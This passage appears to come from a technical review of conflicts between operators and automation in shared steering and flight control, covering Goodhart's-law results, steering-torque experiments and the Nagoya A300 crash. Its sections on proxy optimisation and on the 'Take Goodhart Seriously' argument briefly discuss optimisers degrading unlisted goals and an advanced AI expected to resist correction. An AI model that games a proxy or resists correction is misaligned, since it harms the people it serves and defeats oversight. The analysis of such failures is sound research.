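*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model of limited resources to explain what gets worse under hacking, which the definition of hacking does not specify. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but a constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. The robot's objective includes only *J* of these attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.

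If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is then at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have finished. The robot reduces the omitted attributes because they take up resources it can use elsewhere, even though its objective does not penalise them.

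The paper's example concerns content recommendation, but the same arithmetic applies to a steering assistant. Suppose the driver cares equally about accuracy, smoothness, room for cyclists and a sense of control, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The assistant's objective covers only the first two. If those start at 2 each and the others at about 6.8, the total score is 17.6. As the assistant improves accuracy and smoothness, the total first rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when the first two are about 7.1 and the others are zero. The early gain is real, as in the authority example, and comes from correcting an imbalance.

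The loss in this version is modest because no score can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy can push the person's utility below any chosen level, under two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A driver's sense of control probably can't fall below a level most people could live with, but a cyclist's safety can.

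Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy exactly as it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but designers would have to protect many things they never listed. In the second, the person keeps updating the proxy to contain the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement near the current state if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If the robot might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

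In shared control, the operator's constant presence satisfies the second remedy only if the automation learns from the operator's corrections. A driver who pushes on the wheel changes the car's path, but the push alone does not change the controller's cost function. Learning from the push can also go wrong if the model leaves out the driver's reason for pushing, as happened with the robot that carried a tilted mug.

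### When the discrepancy has heavy tails

Another group of results ignores how the system works and treats optimisation purely as selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measured score *M* as the true goal *G* plus a discrepancy ξ:

*M* = *G* + ξ

Optimising harder means raising the threshold *m* that an option's *M* must exceed for the option to be kept. Whether *G* rises along with *M* depends on how common extreme values are in the two distributions (their tails). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to discrepancies that depend on the goal, and defines four outcomes.

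| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The score stays informative and the expected goal approaches its maximum | An independent discrepancy with lighter tails than a heavy-tailed goal |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum | Goal and discrepancy both normal, with the goal varying more |
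| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum | A goal between 0 and 1 with an independent exponential discrepancy |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | An exponential goal with a heavy-tailed discrepancy that is large when the goal is small |

In the benign case, let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* that of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance. For high thresholds, the expected goal is about

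(*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *m*

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and no covariance, this is 0.8*m*, so each extra unit of measured score still brings 0.8 units of what the designer wanted. The requirement that *a* exceed *b* ensures that score and goal were positively correlated to begin with.

In the weak case, the expected goal levels off as the threshold rises. For example, if the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1, the expected goal stays at about 0.9 once the threshold passes 1. Raising the threshold further adds only discrepancy to the score.

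In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the expected goal falls towards zero as the selection threshold *m* rises. For high thresholds it is about (η ÷ *m*) to the power *b* − 1, where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and *b* now sets how quickly the discrepancy's tail thins out. With η = 1 and *b* = 3, a threshold of 10 leaves an expected goal of 0.01, compared with an average of 1 before selection. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter of its previous value. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this model. The goal falls because the model produces large discrepancies mainly when the goal is small. If the same heavy-tailed discrepancy were independent of the goal, extreme selection would bring the expected goal back to about its average before selection.

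El-Mhamdi and Hoang test for the strong case differently, by checking whether score and goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, and offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. When the discrepancy between score and goal has heavy tails and their overall correlation is 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the limit for the same correlation is roughly one option in 50 billion. Readers of a validation study that reported only the correlation could not tell which limit applied. For a steering assistant, a heavy tail might come from a rare simulator flaw that gives a few dangerous settings enormous scores, while almost every other setting is scored fairly. An engineer who tried ten settings would probably never encounter the flaw, but a program that tried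 ten million might choose one of the dangerous settings because of its score.

### The case for a general limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a policy conclusion from these results. They write about general-purpose AI, but the first part of their argument would apply to any trained controller. Training never fully achieves its objective, because models, data and computing time are finite, and the objective never fully captures what its developers intend. Nobody can find out in advance whether the resulting discrepancy has light or heavy tails, because that would require a formula for the true goal. Maier and colleagues consider the strong case a "plausible default" and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, for instance by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

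The premises that training and objectives are imperfect are hard to dispute, but the step from them to treating the worst case as the default is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover specific families of distributions, and ignorance about the tails doesn't make the worst case likely. They expect heavy tails because the discrepancy between proxy and goal can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. However, the 2025 proof of the strong case also requires large discrepancies to come with low values of the goal. The model of limited resources explains why they would, so it supports their conclusion better than the results on tails do, but only where attributes compete for resources and those omitted from the proxy can fall far.

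The uncertainty that motivates the proposed limit also makes it hard to set. If nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, nobody knows how large a safety margin to leave. In the authority example, a cautious cap of 0.36 would still cut the error from 0.09 to 0.042 if the automation's line were 0.2 metres off, although 0.028 was possible. A cap of 0.69 would bring almost no benefit if the line were 0.4 metres off, cutting the error only to 0.085. Setting the cap too low is therefore the safer mistake in this example, but it gives up some of the possible improvement, and the general argument gives no way to weigh that loss against the added safety.

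Engineers can instead raise a steering assistant's authority in small steps and check at each step whether drivers are better served. They find the breaking point only after passing it, but they can go back. Maier and colleagues reject continued optimisation largely because they expect an advanced system to resist correction, which would make the mistake irreversible. That premise doesn't hold for a lane-keeping controller with an off switch. Their argument therefore supports only a more modest point about shared control, that a rising proxy score is no evidence that the optimum still lies ahead.

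### When the limit on authority moves with the fault

Many arbitration rules adjust authority according to a measured quantity, such as the operator's workload, trust or agreement with the automation. These quantities, too, are proxies for whether the operator needs help or is receiving the right kind, and the automation affects them while the rule is using them to set authority.

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, study this problem for pilot workload, which they define as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. Their earlier method used a filter to keep workload between upper and lower limits, which were updated during the flight based on the aircraft's actual, assisted motion. Unsafe assistance changed the motion, which shifted the limits, and the shifted limits let more of the unsafe assistance through.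 A persistent fault in the automation was enough to cause this, even if the automation did not learn.

Their remedy is to calculate the limits from a flight that the automation cannot influence. A baseline model simulates the same pilot and aircraft from the moment the assistance switches on, but with no assistance at all. The filter then uses three barrier functions, which are quantities that stay positive inside a safe region and reach zero at its edge:

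*b*₁ = workload − lower limit

*b*₂ = upper limit − workload

*b*₃ = η² − (weighted squared deviation of the actual flight from the baseline)

Here η sets how far assistance may take the aircraft from the path it would have followed without help. At each moment, the filter chooses the command closest to the automation's own that also satisfies

rate of change of *b* ≥ −γ*b*

for each barrier, where γ is a positive constant. A barrier may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it nears zero, so it never crosses. The workload limits follow the baseline's workload, with a margin for the largest difference that a permitted deviation can cause. Uzun and Yildiz prove that a command of zero always satisfies all three conditions. The filter can therefore always fall back on leaving the pilot alone.

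The simulated aircraft was an F-16 whose pilot tracked a changing pitch angle. Normal assistance was a copy of the pilot model and switched on after 10 seconds. Four faults were tested, which replaced the normal command with a growing bias, replaced it with a constant value, reversed its sign or multiplied it by 35. The table gives the change in tracking error relative to the pilot alone, whose root-mean-square error was 0.0613 radians, or about 3.5 degrees.

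| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter | Time the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Growing bias | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen at a constant value | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Reversed in sign | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

The filter limited the harm in all four cases. It even recovered some benefit from the amplified command, which made the aircraft unstable when unfiltered. Under the growing bias, the earlier method's limits drifted with the fault, while the new limits stayed fixed. Sign reversal most resembles a conflict of objectives, because the automation always opposes the pilot. The filter left an 11 per cent loss in that case, because an automation that pushes the wrong way can also use the permitted deviation.

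The first row shows the filter's drawback, since it removed more than half of the benefit of assistance that worked. The filter restricts any change from the unassisted flight, good or bad, and its lower limit also prevents assistance from reducing workload too far. Uzun and Yildiz regard very low workload as a risk in itself because a pilot with little to do may lose track of the situation. A larger η would let more help through, but also more of any fault.

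The simulated pilot follows a fixed linear formula, the baseline uses the same formula, and the filter is given the exact pitch angle the pilot wants. A real pilot who noticed a reversed command would change how they flew, and one who decided to climb would change the target angle. The baseline would then be only a proxy for what the pilot would have done alone. The filter also uses the unassisted pilot as its standard, which is wrong when the pilot has missed something. If the pilot alone would have flown into a hill, the filter would restrict how far the automation could steer away from it.

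### Reducing measured conflict as a design target

Measured conflict between the operator and the automation can have the same problem as workload when used as an arbitration signal. If designers reward the automation for keeping conflict low, it gets the reward whether it gives way or the operator does.

If the automation in the point-mass model reduces its position gain from 5.2 to 0.95, the opposing effort drops from 1.8 to 0.5 metres per second squared, and the mass rests 0.07 metres from the person's target instead of 0.25. If the person instead gives up, and their gain falls from 7.3 to 1, the effort also drops to 0.5, but the mass rests 0.5 metres from their target. The measured opposing effort is the same in both cases, even though the person gets nearly everything they wanted in the first and very little of it in the second.

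A fixed controller won't search for ways to reduce conflict by making drivers give up, but one that learns from its conflict score might find one, perhaps by resisting them firmly. An engineer who compares several prototypes and keeps the one with the least conflict could unknowingly select a controller that does this. Tests on recorded driving would miss the effect, because drivers in a recording can't adapt to the new controller. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the same objection to testing recommendation algorithms on fixed data. In their simulation, an algorithm's suggestions gradually changed the user's preferences, and even that very simple model produced a strong Goodhart effect.

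Designers can rule out some of the bad solutions by restricting what the automation may change. If it can lower the score only by moving its own reference towards the operator's or by reducing its own gain, it can't lower it by wearing the operator down. This restricts the set of policies, which can make a proxy safe in Skalse and colleagues' analysis. But the automation can still fail, because its surest way to avoid conflict is to stop acting. In the experiment on emergency steering, designing for minimum conflict would probably have favoured the soft assistant, although drivers hit far fewer obstacles with the stiff one when it worked as intended.

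Measured conflict is safer to use as a warning than as a target. When the score is high, engineers should find out whether the driver or the assistant is right. A fall in the score counts as an improvement only if a separate measurement, such as the car's distance from the line the driver would choose with the assistant off, hasn't become worse.

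## What steering experiments have measured

When people share a steering wheel with an automated controller in a simulator, the two often push in opposite directions. The reason is harder to identify because opposing torques can have several causes. The driver and the controller may be aiming for different paths, or for the same path but starting the turn at different moments. The motor may also just be moving the weight of the driver's arms. Most experiments record the torques without separating these causes.

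### What torques and ratings can show

The simplest measure of conflict is the share of time the driver and the motor apply torque in opposite directions. *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) used it to compare two controllers. This measure does not distinguish a driver who barely resists from one who fights the wheel. *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control* (Ghys, 2020) therefore excluded opposition weaker than a tenth of the controller's largest torque, because drivers were not expected to feel it.

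Researchers also calculate the size of a conflict in different ways. Ghys takes the difference between the two torques, while George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, multiply them and apply a threshold of 0.2 newton-metres. Suppose the driver and the motor oppose each other with 0.5 newton-metres each at one moment, and with 0.25 and 0.95 at another. The difference rises from 1.0 to 1.2 but the product falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24, so the two methods rank the two moments differently.

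Comparing torque directions can also miss real conflict or show conflict where there is none. In a left bend, the tyres push the steering wheel back towards straight ahead, so the driver and the motor may both have to push left even though the driver wants a tighter line, and their disagreement doesn't register as conflict. When the motor starts to turn the wheel, the inertia of relaxed arms briefly resists it, and a sensor may record opposition from a driver who is happy to follow.

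Researchers often report the driver's torque by itself as a measure of effort, but torque can fall without any change in how much the driver likes the path, as in the earlier power-steering example. Several of the studies below therefore add a questionnaire that scores usefulness and satisfaction from −2 to 2. Drivers fill it in after a run, so it can't show which moments they disliked.

### Individual paths and average paths

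Many early steering assistants predicted the car's error at a point some distance ahead and corrected for it, using the same settings for every driver. Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control*, suspected that small mismatches with individual drivers were causing the extra steering torque reported in earlier studies. They adjusted the controller's settings to each driver, which brought its target steering angles closer to the driver's own but did not appreciably reduce the torques, because differences in timing and lateral error remained.

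A simulation in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018) shows that a difference in timing alone can make a driver and a controller disagree. The modelled driver made exactly the same steering movement as the controller, but five seconds later. They disagreed except when the movements coincided. Real drivers would rarely differ from a controller by five seconds, but a shorter delay has the same effect for a shorter time.

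Scholtens and colleagues changed how the controller produced its torque. Their older controller predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead, compared it with the road's centreline and applied a torque proportional to the error. Engineers could not change its path without also changing its corrections. The new controller had a separate reference path, generated by a driver model fitted to the average path the study's participants took when they drove unaided. A feedback torque corrected departures from this path, and a feed-forward torque helped turn the wheel for each bend, even when the car was exactly on the path.

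Sixteen drivers aged 23 to 28 drove through ten bends at 24 metres per second in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, with each controller and unaided. Compared with the older controller, the new one reduced the occurrence of conflict by a factor of 2.3 and the driver's torque by a factor of 3.2. Its ratings for usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly from those of the older controller or unaided driving.

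Conflict fell less than torque did. Drivers also needed 2.8 times as much torque when they drove unaided, with no controller to push against, so most of the reduction came from the motor doing part of the steering. Still, drivers must have largely accepted this help, since anyone who wanted a very different path would have had to push against it.

The new controller differed from the old one in both its path and its feed-forward torque, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. Scholtens and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the feed-forward torque, because the two controllers' feedback torques were similar in size. Another result suggests that matching the driver's average path is not enough to prevent conflict. Conflict was more common in right-hand bends, where the reference path was within about 0.04 metres of the average, than in left-hand bends, where it was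 within 0.17 metres.

Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the less accurate reference for left-hand bends happened to let drivers start cutting the bend as they wanted to, and that drivers then followed it willingly. However, the older controller, which aimed for the centreline, also produced less conflict in left-hand bends. The direction of the bend may therefore explain part of the difference.

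### Varying the path and the torque separately

Ghys varied the two factors independently. In a first session, 85 people drove unaided through bends at 80 kilometres per hour, and Ghys used a set of rules to sort them into driving styles. None of them followed the centreline, although many assistants use it as their reference. Thirty-two drivers returned about eight weeks later, half of them curve cutters and half with the most common style. Each drove with four reference paths: the centreline, each group's average path, and the driver's own average path from the first session. Each driver tried every path with both a weaker and a stronger feed-forward torque.

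Using the driver's own path consistently led to less conflict. Drivers who adapted their steering to the controller had similarly little conflict with the average path of their own group. The clearest mismatch occurred just before right-hand bends, when the common-style path guided curve cutters towards the inside of the bend while they wanted to move outwards. Conflict torque rose by 0.75 newton-metres with the weaker feed-forward torque and by 0.63 with the stronger one. The conflict is therefore at least partly about where the car should be on the road.

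The stronger feed-forward setting also reduced conflict, by up to 87 per cent, and generally received better ratings. This setting does not affect the reference path, so the reduction can't have come from a closer match between the two paths. The finding is compatible with the point-mass model, in which raising a controller's gain increases the opposing effort. The gain in that model multiplies the controller's response to an error, whereas feed-forward torque supplies steering that the bend requires.

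Drivers' satisfaction ratings followed a different pattern from the conflict measurements. With the stronger feed-forward torque, common-style drivers gave their own path a median score of 0.95 and the centreline 0.88. None of them drove along the centreline unaided, so drivers can apparently be satisfied with a path they would not choose. The same drivers gave the curve cutters' path −0.42. The curve cutters gave it only 0.56, although it was their own group's average path, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the four paths.

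In the unaided drives, the median driver used their most common style in only 67 per cent of bends. A reference path averaged from a driver's own data will therefore differ from how that driver steers in some later bends, so some conflict will remain.

### Stiffer wheels

Zwaan kept the reference path fixed and varied how firmly the motor held the wheel around the controller's preferred angle. Fourteen drivers tried four versions at 24 metres per second, on a road with lane widths of 3.6 and 2.2 metres. One version had a low, constant stiffness and another had three times that stiffness. The other two became stiffer when the car was less than two seconds from crossing the lane edge. One stiffened in both directions, and the other only against steering towards the nearby edge.

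The constantly stiff wheel produced larger conflict torques than the other versions on straight roads and in bends with wide lanes. In those bends, drivers were in conflict with it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the others. The point-mass model also predicts larger torques for a higher gain.

The adaptive versions thus avoided much of the conflict that the stiff wheel caused. On narrow roads they also kept its main advantage, which was fewer steering reversals than with the low-stiffness wheel. The stiff wheel had no clear safety benefit for them to preserve, because the time to crossing the lane edge in the most critical tenth of each drive hardly differed between the versions. This may be because the lane-keeping task was easy, but in the emergency steering experiment described earlier, stiff assistance prevented many collisions. Results for the two adaptive versions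 did not differ measurably, probably because their stiffness differed by only about 10 per cent on average.

Neither the ratings nor the drivers' reported workload differed significantly between the four versions. However, Zwaan noticed two groups among the drivers during the experiment. Some disliked the reference path and gave worse ratings as the stiffness increased. Others were comfortable with the support and gave better ratings as the stiffness increased. An average over both groups can look neutral even though most drivers have a clear preference.

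The time in conflict also varied greatly with the road, from 68 per cent on straight sections to less than 1 per cent in bends with narrow lanes. On straight roads the controller aimed for the exact centre of the lane, so any steering away from it counted as conflict. But drivers usually tolerate small errors, and someone who drifts ten centimetres to the left doesn't necessarily want to be there. The high figure on straight sections is therefore due more to the controller's strictness than to disagreement over where to drive.

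In bends, part of the conflict came from a poor path model. Zwaan reused a reference that Scholtens and colleagues had tuned for tighter bends, and on the new road it cut corners more sharply than the drivers did. Zwaan concludes that stiffness controls the size of conflicts, while the match between driver and reference almost entirely determines how often they occur. The claim about how often they occur is too strong, since the stiff wheel also increased the time in conflict in wide-lane bends. This happened because the feed-forward torque stayed the same while the stiffness rose, which narrowed the range of angles drivers could steer without resistance.

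### Obstacles that only one side can detect

In lane keeping, a driver who gives way to the controller ends up slightly off their preferred line. With an obstacle ahead, giving way at the wrong moment can cause a collision. Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose steering controller appeared earlier, tested 11 drivers at 10 metres per second with three schemes for sharing control:

- In Autopilot, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over.
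- In Active Safety, the driver steered until the automation expected a collision and took over.
- In Haptic Shared Control, the driver could overpower the motor at any time.

The table shows how many obstacles the car hit, grouped by which side could detect them.

| Scheme | Both could detect it | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
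| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Haptic Shared Control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |

Haptic Shared Control had the fewest collisions overall, 6 in 330, but the only significant difference between the schemes was that Active Safety had more collisions when the driver could not see the obstacle. A likely reason is that Active Safety intervened late. When the car did avoid an obstacle the driver could not see, it left the centreline an average of 9.0 metres before the obstacle under Active Safety, compared with 11.9 metres under Haptic Shared Control.

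Sharing control also caused collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the automation could detect. Together they hit 9 of 594 such obstacles, while drivers steering alone hit none of 264 visible obstacles and the automation alone hit none of the 24 it could detect. Some of the collisions may have come from conflicts over which side to pass on, but the experimenters did not tell drivers which side to choose, and the hit counts don't show what the driver or the automation intended.

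The controller also used integral action, and its running total of the error reset only after the wheel had matched its preferred angle for five measurements in a row. A driver who held a different angle would therefore have met growing resistance, although the controller's frequent replanning tended to reduce the disagreement.

Drivers had more difficulty avoiding obstacles that the automation had missed, even when they succeeded. Under Haptic Shared Control, cars left the centreline 12.1 metres before an obstacle that both the driver and the automation could detect, but only 9.7 metres before one that the automation had missed. They also swung out further around missed obstacles, typically deviating by 2.9 metres instead of 2.4. These results are consistent with drivers having to overcome a controller that was still steering towards the centreline, although drivers may also have waited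 to see whether the automation would react.

### Passing on different sides

In *Towards Explainable Robots*, Izadi (2022) had 27 people drive a simulated vehicle past obstacles. Izadi instructed them to pass 40 per cent of the obstacles on the same side as the automation and the other 60 per cent on the opposite side. A monitor also showed them whether to hold the wheel firmly or loosely, so both agreement and disagreement occurred with each kind of grip.

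Izadi compared three schemes, all of which applied force to the wheel. In the assistive scheme, the controller's cost function penalised the difference between the actual steering angle and the angle the driver wanted. In the active-safety scheme, it penalised the difference from the automation's target angle, which suits situations when confidence in the driver is low. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a different scheme with the same name, but in Izadi's version the driver and the motor act together throughout.

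The adaptive scheme included both penalties and changed their weights according to the driver's grip force, which served as an estimate of arm impedance. Izadi compared the schemes on obstacle hits, the difference between the two torques, and three measures of the path around the obstacle. In the statistical analysis, the adaptive scheme was the best overall at resolving the conflict while keeping the vehicle safe.

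This experiment comes closer than the others to a pure conflict of references, because the experimenter knew which side each party was aiming for. But the drivers had no reason of their own to prefer the side they were told to take. A driver who needs to turn left after the obstacle might resist longer than one following an instruction, while a driver with no preference might follow the automation.

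Drivers were told how firmly to grip the wheel, so the experiment shows what the controller can do with a firm or loose grip, but not whether drivers naturally grip harder when they are sure of their path. A frightened driver may hold the wheel tightly while hoping that the automation will take over. The adaptive scheme would then give more control to a driver who wants less.

### Feeling understood by the car

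George and colleagues asked whether torque conflict is related to meaningful human control, the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people responsible for it and that someone should remain answerable for what it does. Twenty-four drivers in virtual reality headsets steered a car at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour, overtaking slower traffic on a two-way road. Each drove once unaided, then four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control, in random order. In traded control, the automation gave up authority when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton-metres and began to take it back after the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

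On every run with automation, the controller's reference path led towards a motorcycle, as if the sensors had missed it. Drivers got no warning and had to intervene to prevent a collision. After each run, they scored statements such as "I felt that the automated vehicle understood my intentions" from 1 to 10.

Drivers felt less understood by the car on runs with more torque conflict. The regression slope was −0.34 (p = 0.001) after adjusting for the type of control and the other driving measures. Conflict was not significantly related to whether drivers felt they understood the car or were working with it towards the same goal. Some drivers said the car seemed to misunderstand them when it resisted strongly or returned to its lane too early.

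The controller followed a fixed path and did not adapt to the driver, so it had no information about the driver's intentions. George and colleagues conclude that designers could make drivers feel understood by tuning the torques, even if the controller does not adapt. This supports the earlier warning about using low conflict as a design target, since drivers might feel understood by a controller that does not serve their aims.

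In an exploratory analysis of haptic shared control, drivers had a stronger sense of sufficient control in runs with more conflict (slope 0.39). They may feel in control when they push against the wheel and see that their push has an effect. The result needs confirmation because the analysis did not correct for the many relationships it tested, but it suggests that conflict doesn't always reduce the sense of agency that Collier and colleagues measured with robot arms.

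Drivers reacted faster to the failure under haptic shared control than under traded control. They also applied less peak torque and had a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcycle. Average torque conflict did not differ significantly. The reaction times are not fully comparable, because George and colleagues timed the start of conflict in one mode and the transfer of authority in the other. Time to collision is defined the same way in both modes, so it is better evidence that shared control helped drivers keep a safer distance.

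These measurements don't isolate a conflict of objectives. The driver could see the motorcycle, but the automation acted as if it could not, so part of the conflict on every run came from missing information. The conflict measure also covered the whole run of about 103 seconds, so it combined conflict from the failure with conflict from ordinary disagreements about when to overtake.

### How much comes from different objectives

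Together, these experiments suggest that different objectives explain only part of the measured conflict, although none of them can show what percentage. The best evidence for a real difference in reference paths comes from Ghys, where the same controller caused more conflict when its path suited a different kind of driver. The simulations in that study support this. A modelled driver and the controller were in conflict less than 3 per cent of the time when they had the same path, compared with 4 to 32 per cent when their paths differed.

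The same study provides the best evidence for other causes of conflict, because changing the feed-forward torque greatly reduced it while the path stayed the same. Boink and colleagues also found that closer agreement on steering angles was not enough. In curve driving, how a controller delivers torque probably matters at least as much as its target path. Some of the remaining disagreement over paths comes from poor models of the driver, as in Zwaan's bends, and better models could remove that part without anyone having to decide whose aim should prevail.

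The role of muscles is the least certain. Drivers can tense their arms without changing where they want to go, and a stiffer grip increases the opposing torque. They may also compensate in advance for the torque they expect, as assumed in the Nash model that Na and Cole fitted to drivers' steering. The torque measures described here do not separate these effects from a difference in aims between driver and controller.

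The cause of an opposing torque can't be determined from its size alone, as illustrative numbers for Zwaan's controller show. Suppose the driver wants the same path as the controller but turns the wheel 0.3 seconds late, at 20 degrees per second. The driver and controller are then 6 degrees apart, and if both hold the wheel with the higher stiffness, the opposing torque is about 0.08 newton-metres. A driver who prefers to stay 0.25 metres from the lane centre on a straight road faces about the same torque from the controller's position feedback alone. The first torque fades when the driver stops turning the wheel, but the second lasts as long as the driver stays off-centre by that distance.

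### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would start by giving the driver and the controller the same correct information. Both would detect every obstacle, and each would receive the other's planned path, with the controller's path shown to the driver on a display. The experimenters would also need to check that drivers had understood the display, because a driver who overlooks the planned path may resist the controller for lack of information.

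Experimenters must also know both references, meaning the path the driver aims for and the path the controller follows. They could measure each driver's usual path, and how much it varies, over repeated unaided drives. They could then set the controller's path to match it exactly or shift it sideways by fixed amounts. If the opposing torque increases steadily with the shift, the torque at zero shift estimates the contribution of timing, muscles and ordinary variation. Suppose drivers oppose the controller with 0.05 newton-metres at zero shift and 0.14 newton-metres at a shift of 0.3 metres. About 0.09 of the 0.14 newton-metres would then come from the difference in references.

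In separate runs, experimenters could delay the controller's torque by known amounts without changing its path. In other runs, drivers could hold the wheel with relaxed arms while the motor turned it, to show how much torque the arms produce on their own. Sensors on the forearm muscles could show whether drivers tense up only when they disagree with the controller or whenever the wheel moves unexpectedly.

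Experiments also need to vary the weights in each side's cost function. Experimenters can set the controller's weights directly, but they can only influence the driver's, for instance by paying more for staying close to a marked line on some runs and more for smooth steering on others. In the point-mass model, if both sides have the same target and differ only in weights, their opposition fades as the car reaches the target. If opposition continued in an experiment, it would suggest that the driver had a different target, or that the controller was still correcting errors the driver was content to leave.

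Such an experiment would also need a broader group of drivers and a simulator that moves. Most of the participants described here were young adults, many from one university. In a fixed simulator they could see a bend but not feel the sideways force, which is one of the main reasons drivers prefer one line through it over another.

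## Conflicts of objective in aircraft and cars in service

In a simulator, experimenters choose the automation's path and can tell the driver which side of an obstacle to take, whereas accident investigators have to work out what the operator and the automation were each aiming for from whatever the vehicle recorded. Airliners provide the best evidence because their recorders store control positions, the state of the automation and the pilots' conversation. There is much less evidence from cars in everyday use, and it consists mostly of surveys and counts of which systems drivers keep switched on.

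### A landing and a climb at Nagoya

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, was about to land at Nagoya, Japan. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. In a go-around, pilots abandon the landing, apply high thrust and climb away. The aircraft crashed 100 seconds after he triggered the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. This account follows the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission.

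Two surfaces on the tail raise or lower the nose. The elevators move when the pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel. They are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, which turns more slowly to balance the aircraft, an adjustment pilots call trimming. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so turning the stabiliser by one degree has much more effect than turning the elevators by one degree.

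A pilot who pushed hard enough on the wheel could partly override this aircraft's autopilot. The push disconnected the autopilot from the elevators but left it in control of the stabiliser, so the first officer had the weaker of the two surfaces.

| Seconds after the lever | Altitude (feet) | Automation and aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,070 | Go-around mode comes on and thrust rises | The first officer starts pushing the wheel forward to return to the approach path |
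| 13 | 1,040 | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode and the stabiliser starts to move nose-up | He keeps pushing |
| 31 | 880 | The stabiliser is close to its nose-up limit | His push holds the elevators 8.5 degrees nose-down |
| 44 | 700 | The stabiliser stays where it is | He disconnects the autopilots |
| 52 | 570 | A stall protection adds thrust, which raises the nose | He has just eased his push a little |
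| 58 | 500 | The nose keeps rising | The captain takes over, pushes the wheel fully forward and reduces thrust |
| 66 | 600 | The aircraft climbs steeply | The captain gives up the landing and applies full thrust |

The autopilot was set to climb and the first officer was preventing it, so the autopilot kept trimming nose-up, as a controller with integral action would. The stabiliser moved 7 degrees in about 18 seconds. For part of that time the aircraft flew level and then descended, so the flight path alone gave little sign of how far the stabiliser and elevator had moved apart.

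Disconnecting the autopilots stopped the trimming but left the stabiliser far nose-up. The first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down". The captain then decided to go around, which had been the autopilot's goal a minute earlier. With the stabiliser still far nose-up, the added thrust helped to pitch the aircraft up to more than 40 degrees. It lost speed, stalled and fell.

### Different goals and a misunderstood mode

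According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the design allowed "two control inputs for two different objectives" at the same time, one for landing and the other for climbing. The crew's confusion is a separate issue, and the investigators identified several forms it may have taken.

The captain knew go-around mode was on, because he told the first officer so twice after the autopilots engaged. The crew had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode to leave it, and pressing the landing mode button selected neither. The investigators think the crew probably pressed only that button. They could not establish who engaged the autopilots or whether the captain knew they were on. He may have believed from his experience on the Boeing 747 that he could safely overpower an autopilot. The A300 also had a function that let pilots push on the wheel to help the autopilot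 capture the approach path.

If the crew had known that the autopilot was in go-around mode and moving the stabiliser, they would presumably have disconnected it at once. The autopilot, however, would have continued to climb even if it had received correct information about the crew's intention, because the selected mode alone determined its reference. Their goals therefore really did differ for as long as both were acting. The crew's misunderstanding explains why the conflict lasted half a minute when they could have ended it by pressing a button.

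The Nagoya accident can still be counted as a conflict of objective, though the objection that it was only mode confusion is partly right, since nobody wanted the aircraft to climb. The delivery van's pedal serves an owner who wants to save fuel, whereas go-around mode at Nagoya served nobody. The selected mode was a proxy for the crew's intention, and an accidental hand movement had set it wrongly. But the autopilot followed that mode with correct sensors and no fault, and better measurements of the aircraft's position or speed would have changed nothing.

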